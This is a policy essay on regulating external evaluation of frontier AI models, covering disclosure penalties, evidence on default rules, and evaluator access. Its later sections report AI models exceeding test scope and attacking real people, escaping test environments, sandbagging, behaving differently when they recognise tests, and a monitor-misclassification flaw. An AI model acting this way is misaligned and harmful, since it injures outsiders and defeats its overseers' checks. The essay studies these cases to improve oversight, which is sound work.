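In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, the duty to disclose still does better than voluntary disclosure when a buyer could fix the problem, because a seller who is free to stay silent never tells the buyer about it. One of the exceptions they find resembles the case of AI. If the owner can make repairs before the sale, voluntary disclosure may be better, because the extra surveys it produces can lead to extra repairs. A developer that finds a weakness in its safeguards can likewise fix it before release without telling anyone.

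They also propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose what it found, but only after the buyer has signed. Sellers then test more than they would under an ordinary duty to disclose and less than they would under no duty, and the buyer eventually learns of any bad results. This could suit flaws that a developer can repair while people are using the model. It would be a poor rule for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

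Heavier penalties for concealment do not necessarily lead to more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes damages to buyers if he is found to have withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about, which makes silence more profitable. This effect should be weaker for frontier models if the damages go to injured outsiders or the fine goes to the state, because customers would then expect no compensation.

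### What should trigger the penalty?

Larkfield's choice depends heavily on what it would be punished for. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its model is risky. Suppose also that c is again 5, r is 60 and the evaluator catches every risky model. Evaluation would then cost Larkfield 5 plus a one-in-four chance of paying another 60, for an average total of 20.

A law that punishes only the concealment of known dangers gives Larkfield no reason to pay this, because without a test it has nothing to conceal. A fine ten times larger wouldn't change its behavior. If the law instead imposed a penalty of 30 for releasing a model without an outside evaluation, Larkfield would call the evaluator, and so would any developer that put its chance of a bad result below about 42%. This partly answers the objection that a penalty default can't reveal what a developer doesn't know, because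 the penalty can lead developers in doubt to have an outside evaluator find out.

Larkfield might still test the model privately first. If a decisive test cost 1, Larkfield could go to the evaluator after a good result and pay the penalty after a bad one, which would cost it about 12 on average instead of 20. The penalty would then encourage private testing, which is an improvement on a duty to disclose, but the risky model would be released without repairs unless a regulator followed up.

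Combining the two rules would close this route. If Larkfield also had to disclose the private result, and disclosure led the regulator to insist on repairs, testing first would cost it about 21, while going straight to the evaluator would cost 20. A duty to disclose discourages testing when the developer can remain ignorant for free, but under the combined rules it no longer can. Polinsky and Shavell make the more general point that if a government could perfectly control how much firms find out, it should make them disclose all of it.

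They add that governments control this imperfectly, and they give two examples. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, or to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. A rule that listed particular tests for AI models would have similar gaps, and developers would have little reason to look into them. An evaluator that chose its own questions could cover some of the gaps.

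The rules would also need to keep the developer testing its own models. Under the combined rules, Larkfield saves money by skipping its private test. That does little harm if the outside evaluator is excellent, but if the evaluator catches only three risky models in ten, Larkfield's staff may be the people most likely to notice the others. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring developers to evaluate their models whether or not an outsider does.

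Among the current rules, the European Code comes closest to penalizing missing evaluation, because a signatory that can't find an evaluator must treat the lack of evaluation as extra uncertainty. By contrast, the Illinois ban on false statements can favor developers that test less. It excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer that has run few tests has fewer results that contradict its reassurances. A court might still find it unreasonable to give reassurances based on so little evidence.

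A risky developer can escape a penalty on missing evaluation by hiring a lenient evaluator. An evaluator that caught one risky model in ten would cost a risky developer 11 on average, against 65 for one that caught them all. With the penalty at 30, the developer would pay the penalty rather than hire the strict evaluator, but it would hire the lenient one. A safe developer would pay 5 to either and might not care which it got. If the law accepts any evaluation, the lenient evaluator will get the risky developers' business, and its certificates will look the same as any other evaluator's.

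## Do companies stick with defaults as people do?

The calculations so far assume that a developer compares the cost of an evaluation with the cost of going without one. If so, a default matters only because of the legal consequences of opting out, and it would be almost worthless if developers could opt out with a one-line notice. Governments also like defaults because many people stick with them even when opting out is easy. If companies did the same, a government could get most frontier models tested without a mandate or a heavy penalty. There is a lot of evidence about individuals, but the evidence about companies is thinner and more mixed, and none of the studies below covers AI developers.

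### Pensions and organ donation

The most influential evidence comes from a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, its employees had to sign up if they wanted to pay part of their salary into a 401(k), a workplace pension plan. From then on, the company enrolled all new employees unless they declined, and put 3% of their salary into a low-risk fund. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but a separate comparison suggested that this had almost no effect on participation.

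Automatic enrolment raised participation most among the people who had been least likely to sign up. Participation had ranged from 13% in the lowest pay band to 68% in the highest, and it rose to between 80% and 95% across the bands. So even well-paid employees, who could presumably have found help with the form, responded to the default.

But the default also led some people to contribute less. Of the participants whom the company enrolled automatically, 76% contributed exactly 3% of their pay, a rate that only about one in ten of the other participants chose. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. If people outside the plan are counted as contributing zero, the average across all new employees rose only from about 2.7% to 3.8%. A default length for external evaluations could similarly shorten some of them, because a developer that would have given an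 evaluator 40 days may give only 20 if that is the legal default.

The other standard example is organ donation. People who teach about defaults often show a chart from a 2003 comparison by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019). In four European countries where people had to register as donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. In seven where everyone counted as a donor unless they objected, the rate was between 86% and almost 100%. Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people, who could change any preset answer with a click. When the preset answer was no, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when it was yes and 79% when there was none.

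The effect on donations was far smaller. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant services, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised the number of donors by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Families can still refuse, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to use the organs. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of these laws, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges governments to also invest in transplant services. A default for external evaluation would leave a similar gap, because a developer's consent to a test improves safety only if someone acts on the result.

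Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results on defaults, covering 73,675 people. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect varied widely. Defaults had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 sets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. They had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other decisions and smaller effects on environmental ones, perhaps because people have firmer views about the environment.

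### Does the effect last?

Most of these studies measure a choice once, soon after someone makes it. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) looked at what happens later at nine American companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early researchers had done, suggested the defaults raised saving by 2.6% of income, but a fuller calculation gave 0.6%.

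Several things reduced the effect. Employees who had to sign up themselves did so over time and caught up. Many people left their jobs too early to keep their employer's contributions, and people who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. Employees also turned down the yearly increases more often than earlier research had suggested. In a wider group of 21 pension plans, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

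Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine companies is a small sample. About 60% of customers of Vanguard, a large manager of pension plans, accepted automatic increases. But when the researchers used Vanguard's rates instead, the estimated effect at the companies with automatic increases rose by only 0.4% of income.

The yearly increases are a better model for AI than enrolment is, because an employee joins a pension plan once, whereas a developer would face the question of external evaluation with every new model. The first evaluation under a new default might go ahead because nobody had planned to resist it. By the third, somebody in the company will have worked out what the delay costs. The Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, which had no such default, had one model tested externally but not the next.

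### Would the usual explanations apply to a developer?

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stick with defaults: keeping the default takes less effort than changing it, people read it as advice, and they treat it as the starting point, so any change feels like a loss.

Effort is the easiest of these to put a price on. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Choukhmane in which changing one's pension contribution takes effort equivalent to a $250 cost. That effort, together with job turnover and the rules on employers' contributions, is enough to explain why new employees are slow to join a plan and why those already in it stay. The $5 million evaluation in the earlier example costs a developer 20,000 times as much. If Larkfield could avoid its six-week evaluation with a notice that took a lawyer an afternoon to write, the effort of writing it would hardly affect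 the decision.

Jachimowicz and colleagues didn't find that defaults worked better when they were harder to leave. They urge caution about this result because they had to rely on two coders' ratings of each study, and few of the studies had made leaving really difficult. Governments sometimes make leaving difficult. Chile at first let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. A developer would notice a comparable change only if the new procedure were about as burdensome as a delayed launch.

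The second explanation, implied advice, did predict larger effects in the meta-analysis. Madrian and Shea also thought that many employees had read the 3% rate as their employer's recommendation. A frontier developer is unlikely to defer to a regulator this way, since it knows more about its model than the regulator does. The advice might still reach it indirectly. If the law treats evaluation as normal, a board member, an insurer or a large customer may ask why the company departed from it, and none of them is as confident in Larkfield's tests as Larkfield is.

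Larkfield probably judges evaluation against its release plan. With a launch set for 1 March, six weeks of evaluation looks like a loss whichever option the law makes the default, and this would push the company towards opting out. A developer that has had every model tested for years may instead see dropping the evaluators as the change that needs justifying, because its schedule already includes them and its staff know them. This is the only way that something like ordinary inertia seems likely to affect a large company, and it favours developers that were already volunteering for evaluation.

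Time to think also weakens defaults. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, ran four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and combined the results with those of four pilot studies. They found that defaults had more influence on people who decided quickly, and little or no effect on those who took longer. They studied individuals, and a committee may behave differently. But a company that takes weeks over a release and pays lawyers to read the rules is much more like the slow deciders than the fast ones.

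### How American banks got their customers to leave a default

In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) describes a default that a powerful party wanted people to leave, whereas nobody with much influence over the choice wanted that in the pension and organ donation examples.

American banks used to let customers overdraw their accounts with a debit card and then charged them a fee, on average $27. At the banks one regulator studied, the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of the fees. In 2010 new federal rules stopped banks from charging for overdrafts at cash machines and on one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed to it. The regulators cited the research on pension enrolment and expected most customers to stay with the default. To leave the default, a customer had to see a separate notice about the fees and then agree by a positive act, such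 as making a phone call or ticking a box. Banks had to offer the same account terms to customers who refused.

The customers the rule was meant to protect were the most likely to leave the default. Within months, one large bank reported that 53% of customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year had agreed to the fees, against 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. A federal study of several large banks found lower rates, 45% among the heaviest users and 15% across all accounts. At community banks that offered overdrafts, the rate was 60% across all accounts. Willis warns that the sources differ widely, but one estimate is that banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%.

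Banks achieved this mostly within the rules. They mailed cards that customers only had to tick and return, put a consent button on cash machines, and had staff approach people who were withdrawing money. Some customers could not reach their online account until they answered yes or no. New customers had to tick a box either way, so they could not keep the default by doing nothing. The banks called leaving the default "opting in" to a service, and urged existing customers not to "lose" their protection. In one survey, almost half of those who agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. In another, more than half of the people who had paid one of these fees in the past year did not believe they had ever agreed to them.

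Willis concludes that a default is likely to fail when a company strongly opposes it and can reach the people choosing, and when those people find the choice confusing and have no settled preference. The company must also have enough to gain from opposing the default to justify the effort. For example, a similar rule required card companies to get customers' consent before charging them for going over their credit limit. Other rules capped that fee at about $35 a month, and most card companies decided that campaigning for consent wasn't worth it.

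An AI developer such as Larkfield could opt out more easily than the banks could, because it needs nobody's consent, while the banks had to persuade their customers. Confusion would also play little part. Willis points out that people who understand their options and know what they want are hard to move, whether by a default or by marketing against it, and gives the example of bank employees choosing their own overdraft terms. Developers would mostly be in that position, and would stay or leave depending on which benefited them more. The card companies' case suggests that the law can change the outcome by reducing what a company gains from leaving.

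The banks' tactics are more relevant to rules that a developer can change only with someone else's agreement, such as a standard 20-day evaluation that the evaluator may agree to shorten. The developer would be in daily contact with the evaluator and could keep asking, as the banks did. An evaluator would be harder to mislead than a bank customer, but repeated requests might work just as well.

People sometimes opt out of a default without understanding what they are giving up. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, call this uninformed opt-out. They argue that it can weaken a default when information is hard to get, even though one might expect uninformed people to keep the default. A developer could make the same mistake. Larkfield knows that an evaluation will take six weeks but can't know what the evaluator would find. If it considers only the delay, it may opt out of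 an evaluation it would have found worthwhile.

### What companies do when the choice is their own

In almost every American state, shareholders can by default collect damages from directors who fail to take proper care in their work. Willis also reports that 99 of the hundred largest companies on the Fortune list had changed their articles of incorporation to remove that right. Shareholders have to vote for such a change, but directors draft it and choose when to put it to the vote.

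This is probably the most relevant evidence here for frontier developers. The companies were very large and had excellent lawyers, and the default exposed the people in charge to a legal risk. Nearly all of the companies opted out. An observer could also learn almost nothing from that choice, because careful and careless boards alike had made it.

Some scholars have gone further and argued that defaults in company law hardly matter, because even small corporations have lawyers to change them. In *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do?*, Listokin (2009) tested this on non-mandatory state laws that protect companies from hostile takeovers. He found that such laws make an "enormous difference in outcomes". He also found that companies were considerably less likely to change defaults that favoured managers than defaults that favoured investors. This fits the story of the directors, since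 managers largely control which changes a company proposes. A default of external evaluation would take up managers' time and might embarrass them, so on this pattern they would tend to opt out.

The companies Listokin studied may have stayed with some defaults because opting out would have changed little. Baker (2025) re-examined the effects of takeover statutes with newer statistical methods and found little evidence that they had consistently changed what companies do. Boards already had a stronger defence, the "poison pill", which makes a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive for the buyer. If the statutes added nothing to it, a board had no reason to spend time opting out. That kind of inertia would not help a government whose default takes a developer six weeks.

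The best evidence that companies can stick with defaults as much as people do comes from Switzerland, where two electricity suppliers made renewable power the standard option for existing customers but let them switch. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, followed more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses. About 80% of each group kept the green default, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years.

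Customers that use more electricity have more at stake in their choice of tariff, yet Liebe and colleagues found that consumption had only a weak effect on whether customers stayed with the default. This counts against the idea that companies always weigh the stakes. The study could also compare men and women among business customers, which suggests that one identifiable person handled the contract at many of these firms. For most businesses, the source of their electricity is a minor matter with no deadline, while the release of a flagship model gets the whole company's attention. But developers make minor decisions too, and a standard report format or a published set of starting tests might last for years because nobody bothered to replace it.

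### Explaining a departure in public

Codes of corporate governance in Britain and many other countries let companies leave a default as long as they say why, an approach known as "comply or explain". A listed company either follows a provision, such as the one calling for different people to serve as chair and chief executive, or tells its shareholders why it has not, and this explanation is the altering rule. The European Code of Practice for AI similarly requires a signatory without outside evaluators to justify this to the AI Office.

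The approach suits rules that are right for most companies and wrong for a few. A family firm may have a good reason to let its founder hold both posts, and shareholders who disagree can sell their shares or vote against the board. But the approach depends on what the company writes. A statement that the board "considers its present arrangements appropriate" would count as an explanation, but shareholders would learn nothing from it. The number of companies that complied or explained could therefore be high even if many of the explanations were empty.

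Developers would have at least as much reason to write empty explanations, because the people at risk from a model hold no shares in the company and can't vote against its board. Larkfield could say that its internal testing was "robust and proportionate", but a regulator would need to know which biology tests it had run, how close the results came to its own threshold, and why the launch could not wait six weeks. The overdraft rule also shows that a required notice may achieve little by itself, since banks gave customers the official notice but surrounded it with their own messages.

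### British companies that no longer had to have an audit

Until 2003, British law required a large group of small private companies to have their accounts audited every year. A higher exemption threshold then let them choose whether to be audited. In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, Lennox and Pittman (2011) used the change to study whether lenders learned anything from the choice itself. Their sample was 5,139 companies, according to *Voluntary vs mandatory audits*, Lennox's later summary for Singapore's institute of accountants (ISCA).

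An audit makes a company's accounts more reliable and, if it is voluntary, also shows that the company was willing to let an outsider examine them. Lennox and Pittman separated these two effects by studying companies that were audited both before and after audits became voluntary. These companies' accounts were as reliable as before. The only change was that they now chose to be audited, and their credit ratings rose. Companies that gave up the audit saw their ratings fall, but that fall reflected both the bad signal sent by dropping the audit and the loss of the check itself.

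Some companies dropped their audits once they became exempt, despite inertia. In one survey of small British companies that were already exempt, 42% still had their 2002 accounts audited. In a separate sample of 6,274 newly exempt companies, the number with audits fell gradually over the following three years. Riskier companies in that sample were more likely to keep the audit, as were those that wanted to raise capital. Companies with nervous lenders had the most to gain from reassuring them, so a voluntary audit was no proof that a company was safe.

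This is the most encouraging of these studies for a government that hopes to learn from developers' choices. It shows that opting out of an outside check can hurt a company even when the law sets no penalty, and that professionals notice who has opted out. The British raters had several advantages, though. They could compare thousands of companies and see within a few years which ones failed to pay their debts. Lenders would lose their own money if they ignored a warning. An audit meant much the same thing at every company because the law had recently required all of them to have one.

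Frontier AI has few of these advantages. There are only a handful of developers, and the disasters at issue are too rare for anyone to check a rating against them. "External evaluation" can mean three weeks with an unfiltered model or a few days with the finished product. Unlike the lenders, customers would mostly not bear the loss, though insurers might if they had to pay for the harm. The British companies were also small, so a downgrade could make it harder for them to borrow. A developer with billions in revenue and investors competing to fund it may not care much about one more unfavourable opinion.

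### What would this mean for a developer?

Whether a developer sticks with a default probably depends more on who gains from leaving it than on whether the developer is a company or a person. The table gives predictions for four choices that an opt-out law might leave open. They are inferred from the closest evidence, which comes from other industries.

| Choice | Who gains from leaving the default | Closest evidence | Likely result |
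|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to have a flagship model evaluated before release | The developer, by weeks of delay | Directors' liability | Most leave if a short notice is enough |
| How long the evaluation lasts, if the evaluator can agree to less time | The developer, while the evaluator may want more work | Bank overdrafts | The time shrinks towards what the developer wants |
| Which report format to use | Hardly anyone | Swiss electricity | Most stay |
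| Whether to continue with evaluation after a mandate ends | The developer, unless insurers or customers react | British audits | Depends on who is watching and what they can do |

The first prediction could be wrong for developers that already use outside evaluators willingly. Anthropic and OpenAI brought evaluators into their offices in 2026 though no law required it, so they evidently see some benefit in it or fear criticism if they stop. A default would probably keep them doing this, but it would add little. The harder test of a default is a developer like xAI, which named no outside testers for Grok 4.1.

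A default might also affect decisions inside a company in a way that these studies don't measure. They mostly treat a company as a single decision-maker, but Larkfield's staff disagree about their own biology tests. If no law covers evaluation, the worried team has to ask for one and persuade its managers to accept six weeks of delay. Under an opt-out default, a senior person has to sign a notice declining the evaluation. The worried team may find it easier to object to a document that needs a signature than to get a new expense approved, and the person who signs will know that a court may one day read it. The size of this effect would depend on whether the notice must name the signer and whether the signer must have seen the team's doubts.

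The European Code may provide the first direct evidence, because signatories file their reasons for using an exemption, and the AI Office will be able to count how often each company uses one and for which models. If the exemptions mostly cover small updates to models that outsiders have already tested, companies are using them as the drafters intended. If they cluster around flagship releases and the risks on which a company's own results were closest to its limits, the Office will have reason to think the developers are behaving like the banks.

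## What can external evaluators find out?

Whether external evaluation is mandatory or a default, its benefit to the public is limited by what the evaluator can discover. An evaluator can spend a few days questioning a finished product, or months inside the company with access to its internal systems. The chance of catching a risky model depends on where an evaluation falls between these two, and in the earlier examples that chance largely determined the right size of the penalty.

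### From the agreement to the report

Suppose Larkfield invites an evaluator to test its new model. They first agree on the scope, usually a list of risks. If Larkfield asks only for tests of cyberattacks, the evaluator will learn nothing about the biology question that divides Larkfield's own staff.

They then settle which version of the model the evaluator will get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with making outsiders wait for the release. Safety filters may hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may keep the evaluator from collecting enough results for statistical significance. Any danger the evaluator finds has also reached the public by then. Testing before release avoids the wait, but the developer may keep changing the model after handing over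 a copy, and the results then apply to a model that nobody will use.

The evaluator and the developer also negotiate how much of the model the evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Sometimes it can also read the reasoning text that the model writes before answering, which helps it tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to. The developer may also supply a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, and switch off the separate filters. The evaluator can then compare this version with the ordinary one to estimate how much protection the safeguards add.

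Grey-box access also gives the evaluator some of the numbers inside the model, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. The evaluator can use them to estimate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's activations, the internal signals that pass through it as it works. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether that brings out a hidden ability.

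The evaluator needs time to use any of this. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, an evaluator can run its existing tests, but it will struggle to design new ones for the particular model, fix those that break and repeat those with odd results.

Documents can save some of that time. If Larkfield shared its biology results, the evaluator could go straight to the tests that one team thinks were too easy. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark which of its conclusions depended on this material. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's August 2026 risk report to work from, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

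The developer usually reads the evaluator's report before the public does. METR made minor changes to the review by Jurkovic and colleagues after comments from Anthropic, and stated that none of the review's conclusions had changed. Without a statement like that, readers can't tell whether the developer's comments softened a report's conclusions.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two evaluators can both report that they "tested the model before release" after doing very different amounts of work. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make such reports comparable.

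| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They wrote the levels partly to clarify what the European Code means by "appropriate" access, for which the Code mentions three standards that might suffice. They match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. On this reading, a signatory could defend black-box access with little background information as best practice, even though it is the lowest level in the scheme.

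In January 2026, most evaluators were at or near AL1. Charnock and colleagues found that outsiders often got only black-box access, sometimes with the model's reasoning text. They also found that outsiders often had days rather than weeks to work and couldn't verify the information they were given. Some arrangements improved during the year, and a few evaluators tested helpful-only versions of models or models that developers were using only internally.

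*Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, instead grades how much confidence an outsider's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the outsider relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly comment on one system. At the higher levels, the outsider takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including its security and decision-making. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, where the outsider sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

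An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4. Suppose Larkfield gave its evaluator an earlier, weaker copy of the model. A black-box evaluator would have little chance of noticing. Even an evaluator with white-box access could examine that copy thoroughly and still not know whether it was the one Larkfield planned to release. To find out, it would need to trace the model through the company's training records and servers, which requires a different kind of access.

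### Failing to draw out what a model can do

An evaluator that gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that the model can do it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more attempts. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce these false negatives. They also expect fewer false positives, since an evaluator with more time can check whether an alarming result was a fluke.

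Suppose Larkfield's model refuses all 50 of an evaluator's questions about pathogens. If the evaluator has only the ordinary version, it can report the refusals, but a user who later gets around them may get answers that the evaluator never saw. The reasoning text might show that the model had the knowledge to answer, and a helpful-only version would show more directly whether it did. If that version couldn't answer either, the evaluator could fine-tune it on related material and ask again. If it still couldn't answer, that would be fairly good evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

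The number of attempts matters most for rare behaviour. In a summer 2026 test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

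If the model's true rate was 9 in 43, an evaluator with time for only five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing the behaviour. If the true rate had been one in a hundred, the evaluator would have had about a 65% chance of missing it even with 43 runs, and would have needed about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A popular model may carry out millions of tasks, so its users would encounter such behaviour often. For agents that work for hours on each task, 300 runs can take a lot of time and computing power, so a developer that restricts either makes rare problems harder for the evaluator to find.

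A model could also underperform on purpose. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, some models could underperform when told to, but AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. The models in that report are now at least a year old, so the report is weak evidence about current ones.

### Models that recognise a test

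Evaluation awareness undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that solves a hard hacking problem has the skill whether or not it thought the problem was a test, but good behaviour in a test doesn't establish that the model would behave the same way unobserved.

Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal signals to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card reports such evidence in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Evaluators with only black-box access could not have measured this, because they would have seen only the cases in which the model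 wrote down its suspicion. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

The 43% doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either. One way to find out is to run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt the model to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without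 it and 53% with. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it held more widely, an evaluator whose tests were easy to recognise would see only about a fifth of the cheating that users would experience.

OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gap between tests and real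 use. A model might, for example, mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and ignore a warning that it would have obeyed in real work.

These results may be easier to reconcile than they look. The line peralice added hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence, so Fable 5.2 may have been responding to the purpose. Either way, an evaluator can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

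Evaluators also have to decide how to interpret bad behaviour by a model that believes its setting is simulated. During a test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise, through software they relied on. AISI later re-examined the runs and recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

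Reasoning text has been one of the best ways to notice such things, but evaluators may not be able to rely on it for much longer. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight, including audits before release, could degrade. By December, AISI's tests of unreleased models suggested that this was happening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch undesirable behavior by AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Monitors typically read an agent's actions and reasoning, which are also much of the evidence available to outside evaluators.

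The most direct check is to compare test results with real use. Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, did this by studying what its models did in production. An outsider would need the developer's records to do the same, so for this problem access to the company may be more useful than deeper access to the model.

### Evaluators who stay

Developers now use their most capable models for months of internal work, such as writing code and running experiments, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during that work. Besides the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models under test reached the internet through badly configured test environments and got into other organisations' systems. In August, a news report described a similar incident at Meta. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)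 noted that risks were emerging earlier, during development. An evaluation that starts a few weeks before release comes too late for these risks, and the evaluator usually sees the model without the tools, permissions and monitoring it has inside the company.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) argues for evaluators who work inside the company and can examine its systems as they run. For example, a METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic in March found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misclassify the activity of internal agents, so that it was much less likely to monitor them. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a copy of its systems for an outsider to test remotely, but the outsider would have had trouble confirming that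 the copy was accurate, and Anthropic would have had to keep updating it.

An evaluator on site can also follow up on unexpected findings. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. But they had only six days and no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Both assessments were narrow. METR's work at Anthropic was a pilot that covered only some of the systems for monitoring internal agents, and the work at OpenAI concerned a single incident. The two assessments show that outsiders can find important things this way, but we don't yet know whether outsiders would find most of what matters.

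The argument for continuing evaluation is that the systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as a developer adjusts a model or the software around it. They want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a release or an incident and automated checks of whatever changes daily.

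Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessment that covers at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and developers would have to give reasons for refusing a request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews with follow-up after major events, only as an interim measure.

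Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions, depending partly on how independent the evaluators are to begin with. Biology tests are also still needed, because a team studying Larkfield's monitoring system could work there for a year without learning whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

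### What wider access puts at risk

Access that makes a test more informative can also do more damage if the wrong people get it. Charnock and colleagues mention that researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, which a competitor might want. A helpful-only version could help someone carry out a real cyberattack. An evaluator that studies the safety filters learns how to get around them, and one that works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

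Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the damage could have been far greater if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

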